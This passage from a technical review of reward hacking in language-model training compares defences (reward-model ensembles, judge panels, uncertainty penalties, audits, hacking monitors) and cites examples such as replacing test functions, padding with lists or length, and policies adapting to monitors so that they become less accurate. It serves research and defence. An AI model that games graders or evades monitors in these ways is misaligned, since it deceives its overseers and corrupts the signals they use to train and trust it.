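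| Exploit, 4 graders fooled | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.2 |
| Exploit, 5 graders fooled | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under the mean, the exploit outscores honest work once it fools three of the five graders. With a variance penalty of weight $\lambda = 0.5$, it has to fool four. It has to fool all five under the minimum, or under the variance penalty if $\lambda$ is above 1.8. All the rules fail once the exploit fools every grader, since the graders then agree and the variance penalty has no effect.

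Strict rules, such as taking the minimum score, are also more sensitive to errors in grading honest work. If one of the five graders wrongly gives the honest response 0.1 instead of 0.6, the response's mean score falls only to 0.56, but its minimum falls to 0.1. Under the minimum rule, it then ranks below a bad response that all five graders score 0.2.

The scores also have to be comparable. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so the right $\lambda$ depends on the scale. Reward models also learn from comparisons, which fix only the difference between two scores. One model may therefore score every response to a prompt 5 points lower than another does, and the minimum would then always be that model's score. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, solved this by adding a training term that pulls the two scores in each comparison toward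 a sum of zero.

### Reward models trained with different seeds

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of ensembles as a defense against this problem in language models. Coste and colleagues followed the design of Gao and colleagues, using a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters to label pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. Each proxy reward model in the main experiments had 44 million parameters. To imitate disagreement among human raters, they also ran a version with 25% of the labels reversed.

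Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same data, including the same wrong labels. The models differed only in the random starting values of the output layer and the order of the training examples.

The first test was best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 responses per prompt. The ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single reward model by up to about 30% with accurate labels and about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, selecting by the mean eventually lowered the gold score, but selecting by the minimum or with the variance penalty did not.

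For reinforcement learning, Coste and colleagues used PPO, an older method than GRPO, for 3,000 steps. The two conservative rules alone reduced the decline in the gold score but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably reducing performance. A policy trained on a single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which removed a good part of its improvement.

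The mean apparently did worse because the policy drifted toward responses that some of the reward models overrated. With noisy labels, the variance among the five reward models' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their mean, but only by about 20% when it trained with the variance penalty. Four reward models did noticeably better than three, and a fifth usually added little.

### Flaws that every member shares

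All five reward models in each of Coste and colleagues' ensembles started from the same pretrained language model. To test how much this matters, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy into five reward models for each of three tasks: helpful dialogue, summaries of Reddit posts, and summaries that must be consistent with a source article. This produced 25 reward models per task and size.

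On ordinary test data the 25 models were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when two reward models with different pretraining scored the same 16 dialogue responses or Reddit summaries, the top-scoring one differed more than half the time. Reward models with the same pretraining shared more flaws, and they gave overly high scores to each other's top-scoring outputs.

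Ensembles of reward models with different pretraining worked better than ensembles with the same pretraining. In best-of-n selection on Reddit summaries, the largest single reward models picked summaries that beat the original policy's summaries 85.3% of the time. Averaging five reward models raised this to 87.3% when they had the same pretraining and 90% when their pretraining differed. In reinforcement learning, gold scores fell in many runs that used ensembles with the same pretraining. With different pretraining, they fell only when the ensemble consisted of the smallest reward models.

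The choice of rule mattered less than in the earlier experiment. The mean usually performed best or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives. Conservative rules performed slightly better only for the smaller reward models on Reddit summaries. Together with Coste and colleagues' results for noisy labels, this suggests that penalizing disagreement helps mainly when individual reward models are unreliable.

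Even the ensembles with varied pretraining did not prevent several exploits. In dialogue, the share of responses formatted as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer stretches of the original post. Summaries trained for consistency became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid contradicting the source. Every reward model in the ensemble favored these changes, so neither the variance penalty nor taking the minimum score discouraged them.

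Eisenstein and colleagues argue that the members of an ensemble disagree mostly about borderline cases. On responses far from the training data, they may all extrapolate the same pattern incorrectly. For instance, if people slightly prefer longer summaries, each reward model may learn that much longer ones are much better. Training moves the policy toward these unfamiliar responses.

### Cheaper ensembles

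Running five full reward models takes about five times as much computation as running one, and all five have to fit in memory. Sharing the main network and giving each ensemble member only its own output layer reduces both demands, but *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) warns that this may considerably limit the members' diversity. An intermediate option is to give each member a small set of additional weights, a technique called LoRA. According to the overview in *UMM-RM* (2025), one comparison found that LoRA ensembles resist reward hacking better than ensembles that differ only in the output layer.

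Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, merge the ensemble into one model. They fine-tune several reward models from the same pretrained model, with different settings, and average their weights. Averaging the weights of unrelated networks normally produces a useless model. *WARM* relies on the observation that networks with the same pretraining stay *linearly connected*, meaning that any point on the straight line between two networks' weights gives a network that is nearly as accurate. The merged model takes no more computation to run than a single reward model.

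Weight averaging requires the members to share their pretraining, so the developer cannot use the kind of diversity that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. The merged model also returns only one score, so the developer cannot take the minimum or penalize disagreement. In the example with five graders, weight averaging would behave roughly like the mean, so an exploit that fools three of them would succeed.

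### How many votes a panel of judges is worth

If different pretraining makes reward models more independent, judges from different companies should be even more independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested this with nine language models from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. A hundred people had answered each of the 1,000 questions, and Kohli took their majority answer as correct.

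Kohli measured how strongly each pair of judges tended to err on the same questions. If $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, then $k$ judges carry about as much information as

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

independent ones. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 votes. The first five already provided 1.96, and adding more judges of the same kind could never raise the total above $1/\bar\phi$, or about 2.6.

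A panel of nine judges reached 72.0% accuracy by majority vote, while its best member reached 71.8% alone. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. More elaborate ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even with access to the correct answers.

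Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagree, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. But the panel was also worth only about two votes on RewardBench, a test in which judges choose the better of two responses.

Newer judges are more accurate, but their errors are no less correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 RewardBench comparisons. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, which makes the three judges worth about 1.4 independent votes. Across a larger set of six frontier models, judges from different companies were about as correlated as three Gemini models were with each other. Retraining a judge with a new seed and adding the copy to a panel gained only 0.11 votes.

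Suppose two judges are each wrong on 8% of comparisons. The second judge would disagree with 92% of the first judge's mistakes if their errors were independent, but with only about 40% if their errors had a correlation of 0.56.

Hossain and colleagues found much lower correlations, about 0.07, between frontier judges and small open-weight ones. By the same calculation, a small judge that is wrong 34% of the time would dispute about 55% of a frontier judge's mistakes, but also a third of its correct verdicts. On RewardBench, a panel of six frontier and five small judges was worth 3.8 independent votes, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges from different companies. The mixed panel did better on a set of safety comparisons, 71.3% against 68.0%, where the frontier judges were much less accurate.

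A developer could also give less weight to agreement between closely related judges, similar to how Block Dropout groups overlapping criteria. Hossain and colleagues tried this and found that the best rule depends on whether most judges share a mistake or only a small group does. They then used 100 trusted labels per dataset to choose among several rules, and chose the ordinary majority vote on all eight outside datasets.

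Average correlations between judges also describe ordinary responses, while training pushes a policy toward unusual ones. A single flaw shared by all the judges is enough for reward hacking, and the responses that exploit it can be so rare at first that they hardly affect the measured correlation.

### Training on two judges

In their review of research up to September 2026, Gupta and Joshi listed methods for combining correlated judges as untested in reinforcement learning. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) have since trained policies on pairs of judges. They used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 steps on medical and science questions. Each judge gave every response an overall rating based on its rubric.

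When the two judges' ratings differ by more than a set share of the scale (30% in medicine), their method gives the response the average reward of the group's remaining responses instead of subtracting a penalty. The response's advantage is then zero, so the policy learns nothing from it. The method also gives more weight to the judge whose own rating is more certain.

The table shows scores on the medical benchmark HealthBench. GPT-4o-mini was both a training judge and the main evaluator, so Liu, Harrington and colleagues had an unrelated model, GLM-5.3-Flash, regrade many of the responses.

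| Reward used in training | Score from GPT-4o-mini | Score from GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 29.6 | 28.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.8 | 33.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.9 | 30.8 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, mean | 30.7 | – |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, mean, disputed responses dropped | 34.7 | 32.2 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by certainty | 33.0 | – |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted, disputed responses dropped | 36.4 | 35.5 |

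Averaging the ratings of Gemini and DeepSeek gave a result between those of the two judges. Dropping the 5% of responses on which they disagreed most raised the score by 4 points, to slightly above DeepSeek's, but the independent evaluator rated the policy trained on DeepSeek alone higher. The full method, with DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, stayed ahead under both evaluators, by 2.3 points under the independent one.

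Chance may account for part of this lead. On a sample of 1,000 HealthBench prompts, the policy trained on the plain mean of Gemini and DeepSeek scored 31.4. Dropping 5% of responses gave 33.0, but dropping 2% gave 27.3 and dropping 9% gave 30.1. Ignoring one response in fifty seems unlikely to lower the score by 4 points, so differences between training runs are a likelier explanation. Liu, Harrington and colleagues averaged five runs per setting on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with an answer key. The full method scored 41.2% and the best single judge 40.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

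Using two judges can cost less than using one. The two judges' fees for one run came to $4.46, while using GPT-4o as the only judge cost $18.42 and led to a lower score. Querying the two judges one after the other doubled the grading time.

In four further runs that paired GPT-4o-mini with a newer DeepSeek model, GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating to 99.6% of the responses dropped because the two judges disagreed. One dropped response argued for overriding a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother, although the rubric required the answer to respect the refusal. GPT-4o-mini rated the response 4.99 out of 5, and the DeepSeek model rated it 1.96.

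Dropping this response kept the policy from learning a bad answer, but it also discarded DeepSeek's correct low rating. Liu, Harrington and colleagues warn that their filter can remove cases where only one judge detects a safety problem. Taking the lower of the two ratings would have penalized the response. But the disagreements were so one-sided that this rule would be nearly the same as using DeepSeek alone whenever the two judges differed widely.

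Neither pair of judges corrected a fault that appeared with every judge. On questions about genuine medical emergencies, the five policies trained on single judges and the two trained on pairs with filtering all scored 1 to 6 points lower than the untrained model.

### How far to trust the gold judge

Conclusions about ensembles depend on the gold score, and gold graders have flaws too. In Coste and colleagues' experiment, the gold model was correct by definition because it had produced the labels the proxies learned from. If it overrated long answers, writing long answers counted as an improvement. This may be one reason their results look more favorable than those of Eisenstein and colleagues, who used human preference data and examined the responses for exploits.

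A gold grader can also miss hacking if it was trained on the same data as the proxies. Eisenstein and colleagues mainly evaluated policies with a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preferences as the proxies. When they instead used PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those preferences, they found that more of the policies got worse as training moved them further from their starting point.

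A panel of strong judges is a common alternative. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to check which criteria a policy had really learned to meet. At regular intervals during training, the paper measured the share of criteria newly accepted by the training judge that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

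These figures are low estimates, because a single dissenting panel member was enough to clear a criterion. They also leave out any mistake that the whole panel shares with the training judge. If the three panel judges were as correlated as the frontier judges that Hossain and colleagues tested, their agreement would provide little more evidence than one judge's verdict. Even when all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were wrong on 9% of the questions.

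The panel's instructions also matter, since its members preferred the trained policy to the untrained model only when they used the rubrics. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded responses for including something, and very little penalized errors or padding. A gold judge that uses the training rubric will therefore miss whatever the rubric leaves out.

A policy can also learn to mislead a gold judge that never rewards it directly. This happened in experiments by Liu, Yu and colleagues, where the small training judges had learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to target the deception did not help. A rising gold score can thus mean either that the policy has improved or that its exploit works on both the training judge and the gold judge.

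Adding related judges to the evaluation makes this worse if the developer treats their votes as independent evidence. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, the difference between two sets of responses looked statistically significant when every vote counted separately but not when each example counted only once.

Where an answer key exists, a developer can use it instead of judges for the final evaluation. For open-ended tasks, somebody has to read samples of the responses. Both Eisenstein and colleagues and Liu, Yu and colleagues found their policies' exploits this way, after the automatic graders had rewarded those exploits.

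## Penalizing uncertainty estimated from a single grader

An ensemble shows which scores are uncertain, but the developer has to train and run several graders. Another approach uses less compute by estimating uncertainty from a single reward model, then lowering the reward or weakening the update for responses whose scores look unreliable. Like an ensemble, it deters an exploit only if the grader's scores for that exploit are uncertain.

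### Distance from the training data

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) proposed an early method of this kind, AdvPO, in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*. It relies on the two-stage structure of a reward model. A large network turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers, called *features*. A final layer then multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The network learned its features mostly from large amounts of ordinary text, but the final weights come only from a limited set of human comparisons. If few responses in those comparisons had a large value for some feature, its weight is very uncertain.

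Write $e$ for a response's features and $\hat\phi$ for the learned weights, so that the score is $\hat\phi^\top e$. Zhang and colleagues summarize the features $e_i$ of all the training responses in a matrix $M$ and compute the uncertainty $U$:

$$M = \lambda I + \sum_i e_i e_i^\top, \qquad U(e) = b\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1} e}$$

Here $\lambda$ is a constant that keeps $M$ invertible, and $b$ limits how far the true weights may be from the learned ones. $U$ is large when a response's features point in a direction that the training data rarely covered. The lowest score possible with weights within this range is $\hat\phi^\top e - U(e)$.

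For example, suppose two features, detail and flattery, each have a learned weight of 1. The training responses varied a lot in detail but little in flattery, so $M$ has 100 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Let $b = 2$.

| Response | Detail | Flattery | Score | Uncertainty | Lowest plausible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Exploit | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

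The exploit has the higher score, but the honest response has the higher lowest plausible score.

A developer could subtract $U$ from each response's score separately. AdvPO instead looks for a single set of weights for the whole policy: the set within the range that makes the policy look worst compared with some reference responses, such as human-written ones. If $g$ is the policy's average features minus those of the references, the policy maximizes

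$$\hat\phi^\top g - b\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1} g}$$

minus the usual KL penalty. With the honest response as the reference, a policy that always used the exploit would get $1 - 3.0 = -2.0$, while copying the reference would get 0.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this is less pessimistic than penalizing each response separately, because one set of weights cannot be the worst for every response at once. Suppose one response is two units more flattering than the reference and another is two units less. Separate penalties would apply to both, but the differences cancel in the average.

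### How AdvPO performed

Zhang and colleagues first used a gold reward model with 13 billion parameters to label training data for a proxy with 7 billion. They mislabeled 30% of the pairs at random and trained policies without a KL penalty. With ordinary PPO, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score eventually fell. AdvPO largely prevented this fall. The uncertainty $U$ also grew with the gap between the two scores, in dialogue and in summaries of Reddit posts. Disagreement among three smaller reward models tracked that gap less well, especially on the summaries.

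They then trained on real human preferences, with a KL penalty in every run. GPT-4 compared the resulting responses, and people decided the cases where it called a tie or its verdict depended on which response it saw first. On 100 Reddit posts, AdvPO's summaries beat PPO's 75 times and lost 18 times.

Much of that lead came from the reference summaries. Against a version of PPO that also used them, AdvPO won 55 times and lost 39 times, a difference that chance could produce. Without references, AdvPO won 17 times and lost 74 times against the full version. The choice of checkpoints also helped AdvPO. Zhang and colleagues picked the PPO checkpoint with the highest proxy score, which can favor a hacked policy, but for AdvPO they also required that uncertainty had not kept rising.

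### Whether exploits look unusual

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) provide the best direct evidence that exploits occur in unfamiliar responses, in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. They trained a reward model to discard information that does not help predict human preferences, then compared the features of responses written before and after reinforcement learning. Responses that GPT-4 identified as hacked were far from those of the starting model, while the trained policy's normal responses stayed close. The pattern held across four language models and 15 datasets. The researchers measured distance relative to the normal spread in each direction, much as $U$ does, and penalized the policy for it during training.

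This supports the assumption for one specially trained reward model, but an ordinary reward model's features may separate hacked responses from normal ones less clearly. The evidence also relies on GPT-4's labels, so an exploit that fools GPT-4 counts as a normal response. Such exploits may be the ones that look most like normal responses.

In another 2026 method, the experiments guarantee the assumption by design. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, proposes UARD, which divides an action's estimated value $\mu$ by a term that grows with uncertainty:

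$$J = \frac{\mu}{1 + \lambda(\alpha\,\sigma_m + \beta\,\sigma_h)}$$

Here $\sigma_m$ is the disagreement among five networks that estimate the value, and $\sigma_h$ is the disagreement among three simulated human annotators. UARD therefore needs more than one grader. With Singha's settings ($\lambda = 2$, $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$), a value falls to a third of its original size when $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_h$ both equal 1.

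Singha tested UARD on grid mazes and simulated robots, not on language models. In the largest maze, reaching the goal earned 10 points, and each of three traps earned a misleading 4. Over the last 100 episodes, a standard agent entered the traps about 4,290 times and the UARD agent 274 times. Singha also added 10%, 20% and 30% random noise to the annotators' rewards. With 30% noise, standard agents averaged 23.4 safety violations, up from 6.2 without noise, while UARD agents averaged 0.4, up from 0.3.

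However, Singha programmed one annotator to give much noisier rewards at the traps than elsewhere, with a standard deviation of 1.0 instead of 0.2. The annotators therefore disagreed more at the traps even before the extra noise was added, and they still did afterward. The results show that discounting works when annotators disagree about exploits, but they do not show that real annotators would disagree.

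Avoiding the traps may also have kept the agent from completing its task. In one maze UARD's true return was −4.0, which is what an agent would get for taking all 40 steps, at −0.1 each, without reaching the goal. The formula also makes a bad action look better under uncertainty when $\mu$ is negative, because dividing by a larger number moves the value closer to zero.

### Discounting advantages that could change sign

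*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) focuses on a narrower kind of error, one that changes the sign of a response's advantage. Training then reinforces a bad response or discourages a good one.

Their method, SignCert-PO, calculates how much the reward model's final weights would have to change to flip each sign. If response $j$ has advantage $A_j$ and features $h_j$, and $\bar h$ is the average of the features in its group, the smallest such change is

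$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h\rVert}$$

The method then replaces the advantage with the least favorable value that it could take if the weights moved by up to $\varepsilon$:

$$\tilde A_j = A_j\left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{\Delta_j}\right)$$

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. If a response has an advantage of +1 and a feature distance of 2, its advantage falls to +0.6. At the same distance, an advantage of +0.3 falls to −0.1, so training now discourages the response. The developer sets $\varepsilon$ by choosing what share of responses should have their updates reversed in this way. In the best setting for the smallest model, that share was 40%.

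Unlike AdvPO, SignCert-PO does not need the reward model's training data, which developers often lack when they use someone else's reward model. It also adds almost no time to a training step, while AdvPO made each step about 50% longer.

Ono and colleagues compared the methods on Reddit summaries and on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. The table shows how often, in percent, a gold grader preferred the policy's response to a reference response.

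| Task and model | Before training | Dr. GRPO | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 58.1 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

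SignCert-PO helped most where ordinary training did badly and made little difference where ordinary training already worked well. On summaries with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best score, 78.3, came from a different method, which keeps the policy close to responses that the starting model might have written. Ono and colleagues chose every method's settings by the gold score on the evaluation prompts, which a developer without a gold grader could not do. An unrelated judge, Gemma 3 27B, gave lower win rates for the Pythia 1B policies but ranked the methods in the same order.

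### Steering away from sharp peaks

Gradient regularization does not estimate uncertainty for individual responses. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from the idea that true quality changes gradually. If two nearly identical responses get very different scores, the grader must be wrong about at least one of them. A policy that earns its reward from such a narrow peak would lose much of it after a small change to its weights. Training therefore maximizes

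$$J(\theta) - \gamma\,\lVert\nabla J(\theta)\rVert^2$$

where $J(\theta)$ is the average reward of a policy with weights $\theta$, and the gradient $\nabla J$ measures how steeply that reward changes with the weights. The penalty favors policies in flat regions. To apply it, Ackermann and colleagues compute the gradient a second time after nudging the weights. In their mathematics experiments this lengthened an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which hardly matters when generating the responses takes 7.4 seconds.

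They prove a link between flatness and accurate rewards, but only for continuous actions with normally distributed variation. Language models choose among discrete words, so the evidence for them is experimental. In one experiment, the reward model became more accurate on the policy's summaries as the gradient shrank. In another, a small judge graded school mathematics with access to the correct answer. The policy learned to fool it with extra brackets and invented HTML tags, and the gradient grew as the hacking began.

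### Confident mistakes that escape

$U$ is small when the training data covered a kind of response well, even if the reward model is wrong about it. Suppose that in the earlier example people had compared many flattering responses, so that both diagonal entries of $M$ were 100, and had tended to prefer them. The exploit's uncertainty would fall to 0.6 and its lowest plausible score would rise to 3.4, above the honest response's 2.4.

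Feature distance might still catch some exploits that ensembles miss, because an unfamiliar response stays far from the training data even when every ensemble member overrates it. It would be less useful against the overuse of lists that Eisenstein and colleagues found, because their human preference data already contained lists.

SignCert-PO is weak against confident mistakes in a different way. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, an exploit with an advantage of +3 and a feature distance of 4 keeps an advantage of +2.2, or 73%, while an honest response with an advantage of +1 and a distance of 2 keeps 60%. The exploit gets a larger penalty because it is more unusual, but it loses a smaller share because its advantage is three times as large.

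Measurements by Ono and colleagues suggest that this matters in practice. When they grouped responses by how much the method discounted them, the size of the advantage varied strongly between groups, while feature distance varied little. The method mostly discounted responses with advantages close to zero rather than unusual responses. A version that ignored feature distance still reached 54.3% with Pythia 1B, compared with 60.0% for the full method.

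Even with SignCert-PO, the reward model made many errors. Over that training run, it ranked pairs of the policy's responses correctly about 63% of the time, up from 53% without SignCert-PO. When Ono and colleagues cut the KL penalty to a tenth of its usual strength, the gold score collapsed with or without SignCert-PO.

Gradient regularization would fail in the equivalent way if it steered training into a broad, flat region with wrong rewards. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their penalty could do this, though they did not observe it and know of no grader with such a region. The flawed verifier that accepted any answer containing "python" may have one. Once a policy reliably writes that word, small changes to its weights leave the reward at its maximum, so the gradient is close to zero.

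### Good responses that lose out

The same formulas penalize good responses of an unfamiliar kind. Suppose the second feature measures worked examples instead of flattery, and these do help the reader. A response with 2 units of detail and 3 of worked examples then deserves its score of 5. But its uncertainty is 3.0, so its lowest plausible score is 2.0, below the plainer response's 2.4.

The experiments measure this downside only indirectly, through average quality under stricter discounting. The table below covers an experiment in which Ono and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on summaries and varied the share of updates that SignCert-PO reversed.

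| Share of updates reversed | Gold win rate (%) | Reward model accuracy on the policy's responses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 66.9 | 65.8 |
| 10% | 66.0 | 67.1 |
| 30% | 63.7 | 69.3 |
| 50% | 53.6 | 71.7 |

Stricter discounting kept the policy where the reward model was more accurate, but the policy's summaries got worse. The same happened with Pythia 1B when the reward model was trained on 20 times as many comparisons. In that setting, ordinary training reached 64.1% and SignCert-PO reached 43.0% to 56.1%, depending on its strictness, although it again made the reward model more accurate on the policy's responses. Each of these Pythia results comes from a single run.

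These results make it hard to choose the strength of the penalty. Zhang and colleagues describe the same problem in AdvPO, where the range may exclude the true reward if $b$ is too small, and the policy learns little if $b$ is too large. Singha found that a very high $\lambda$ kept the agent from reaching the goal efficiently. Reward model accuracy is a poor guide to the right setting, since it kept improving in the Qwen runs while quality fell.

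### Gains over a KL penalty

The simplest alternative, a KL penalty, acts on the probabilities of individual words, so it penalizes harmless rewording as well as new exploits. Miao and colleagues argue that penalizing distance in a reward model's features leaves the policy more freedom, because a reworded response can keep nearly the same features.

Ackermann and colleagues made the most systematic comparison. In their reward-model experiments, they tuned the strength of each penalty for each model size. The first three rows of the table show win rates against reference responses, and the other rows show accuracy on school mathematics, all in percent.

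| Grader used in training | Qwen2.5 model | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.5B | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| Reward model | 1.5B | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| Reward model | 3B | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| Language-model judge | 0.5B | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Language-model judge | 1.5B | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |
| Check against the correct answer | 0.5B | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
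| Check against the correct answer | 1.5B | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |

Gradient regularization did best in every row, but the KL penalty often achieved most of the same improvement. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model and the judge, the KL penalty achieved about 54 of the 66 points that gradient regularization gained. Gradient regularization also helped when the grader checked answers against the correct ones, which left much less to exploit. Ackermann and colleagues attribute this partly to the policy focusing less on an easy formatting reward. Some of the gains in the other rows may also come from steadier training.

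SignCert-PO works alongside a KL penalty. Ono and colleagues tried six KL settings with Pythia 1B, including no penalty. Ordinary training ended at 21.0% with the best setting, and adding SignCert-PO at that setting raised the result to 60.0%. But ordinary training had peaked at 55.8%, so stopping at that peak would have recovered about 35 of the 39 points. Retraining the reward model on the policy's new responses, without SignCert-PO, reached 57.6%.

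The size of the gain also depends on how good the reward model is. Ackermann and colleagues used the same Pythia model, summarization task and gold reward model, and their ordinary GRPO run with a KL penalty reached 62.2%. When Ono and colleagues trained their reward model on five times as many comparisons, ordinary training reached 63.3% and the best SignCert-PO setting reached 68.0%, so the advantage fell from 39 points to about 5.

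## Random audits and monitors with random errors

An uncertainty penalty lowers scores that look unreliable without checking whether the response is correct. An *audit* is a trusted check of correctness that costs too much to run on every response, so the developer runs it on a random sample and penalizes the exploits it finds. A *monitor* is a cheaper second grader that checks every response for signs of hacking but makes mistakes. Either one can remove the incentive to use an exploit if it catches the exploit often enough.

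### How many exploits a check must catch

Suppose an exploit earns a reward of 1 if it goes undetected and −1 if the check catches it, while an honest attempt earns 0.35 on average. If the check catches a share $a$ of exploits, an exploit earns $1 - 2a$ on average, which is less than an honest attempt earns when $a$ is above 32.5%. On problems where honest attempts succeed only 2% of the time, $a$ has to be above 49%.

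False alarms raise these figures, because they cost honest responses the same 2 points. Let $h$ be the average reward for honest work, $f$ the share of honest attempts that the check wrongly flags, and $P$ the number of points it subtracts. The exploit then loses when

$$a - f > \frac{1-h}{P}$$

A 10% false alarm rate raises the required catch rates from 32.5% to 42.5% and from 49% to 59%. The difference $a - f$ is Youden's index again, for the monitor instead of the verifier. An accurate audit causes no false alarms, so $f$ is zero and $a$ is the share of responses audited.

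By this formula, a larger penalty allows rarer audits. If $P$ is 10, auditing 6.5% of responses is enough when honest attempts average 0.35. For a monitor, however, false alarms limit the size of the penalty. Once $fP$ exceeds $h$, an honest attempt earns less on average than a worthless response that the monitor never flags. With $P = 10$, that happens when the false alarm rate exceeds 3.5%.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can also prevent a larger penalty from compensating for rarer audits. Suppose eight responses to a hard prompt include one exploit and seven honest failures that score 0. The exploit's advantage is about +2.6 if the check misses it and about −2.6 if the check catches it, whether the caught exploit scores −1 or −9. On prompts like this, the check has to catch more than half of the exploits to make their average advantage negative, however large the penalty is.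 Without the division, a larger penalty does compensate for rarer audits.

### Monitors whose mistakes have no pattern

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared real monitors with simulated ones that made purely random mistakes. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on programming problems, with ten random seeds per setting. The prompt named the function that would test the program. If the program defined a function with the same name, that function replaced the real tests. A program that compiled earned 0.5 points, and one that passed the tests earned 3 more. Without a monitor, the policy learned to replace the tests in all ten runs.

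The researchers could run the real tests separately, so they knew which responses were hacks. They simulated monitors with 90%, 70% and 50% accuracy by flipping these true labels at random. A flagged response lost 3 points. Under the 90% monitor, a hack earned 3.5 points one time in ten and 0.5 otherwise, or 0.8 on average. The policy could solve about 35% of the problems by the time hacking usually began, so an honest attempt averaged about 1.25 points after penalties for false alarms. The same calculation gives the other rows of the table.

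| Simulated monitor | Average reward for a hack | Average reward for an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 1.55 |
| 90% accurate | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 70% accurate | 1.4 | 0.65 |
| 50% accurate | 2.0 | 0.05 |

A monitor with 50% accuracy leaves the hack's lead at 1.95 points, exactly what it is without a monitor.

The real monitors were a judge, Qwen3 235B, and a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations. Before training, the judge classified 86% of test responses correctly and the probe 76%. Most runs with these monitors still ended in reward hacking. The simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy did as well or better at both suppressing hacking and preserving the policy's ability to solve problems. Wong and colleagues attribute this to the simulated mistakes having no pattern. The policies adapted to the real monitors during training, which made those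 monitors less accurate.

Adaptation is only part of the explanation, because the expected rewards also differed from the start. If the penalty equals the reward for passing and honest attempts succeed 35% of the time, the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate, $a - f$, has to exceed 0.65 for honest attempts to earn more than hacking. The 90% monitor reaches 0.8. On the test responses, the judge caught 67% of hacks with 3.5% false alarms, which gives 0.64, and the probe reached only 0.41. Even if the policy had never adapted, hacking would have earned slightly more than honest attempts under the judge and clearly more under the probe. The comparison between the judge and the simulated 70% monitor is better evidence for adaptation, because the judge did no better even though the monitor reached only 0.4. Still, hacking earned more than honest attempts under both, so the monitor did not have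 to perform well to match the judge.

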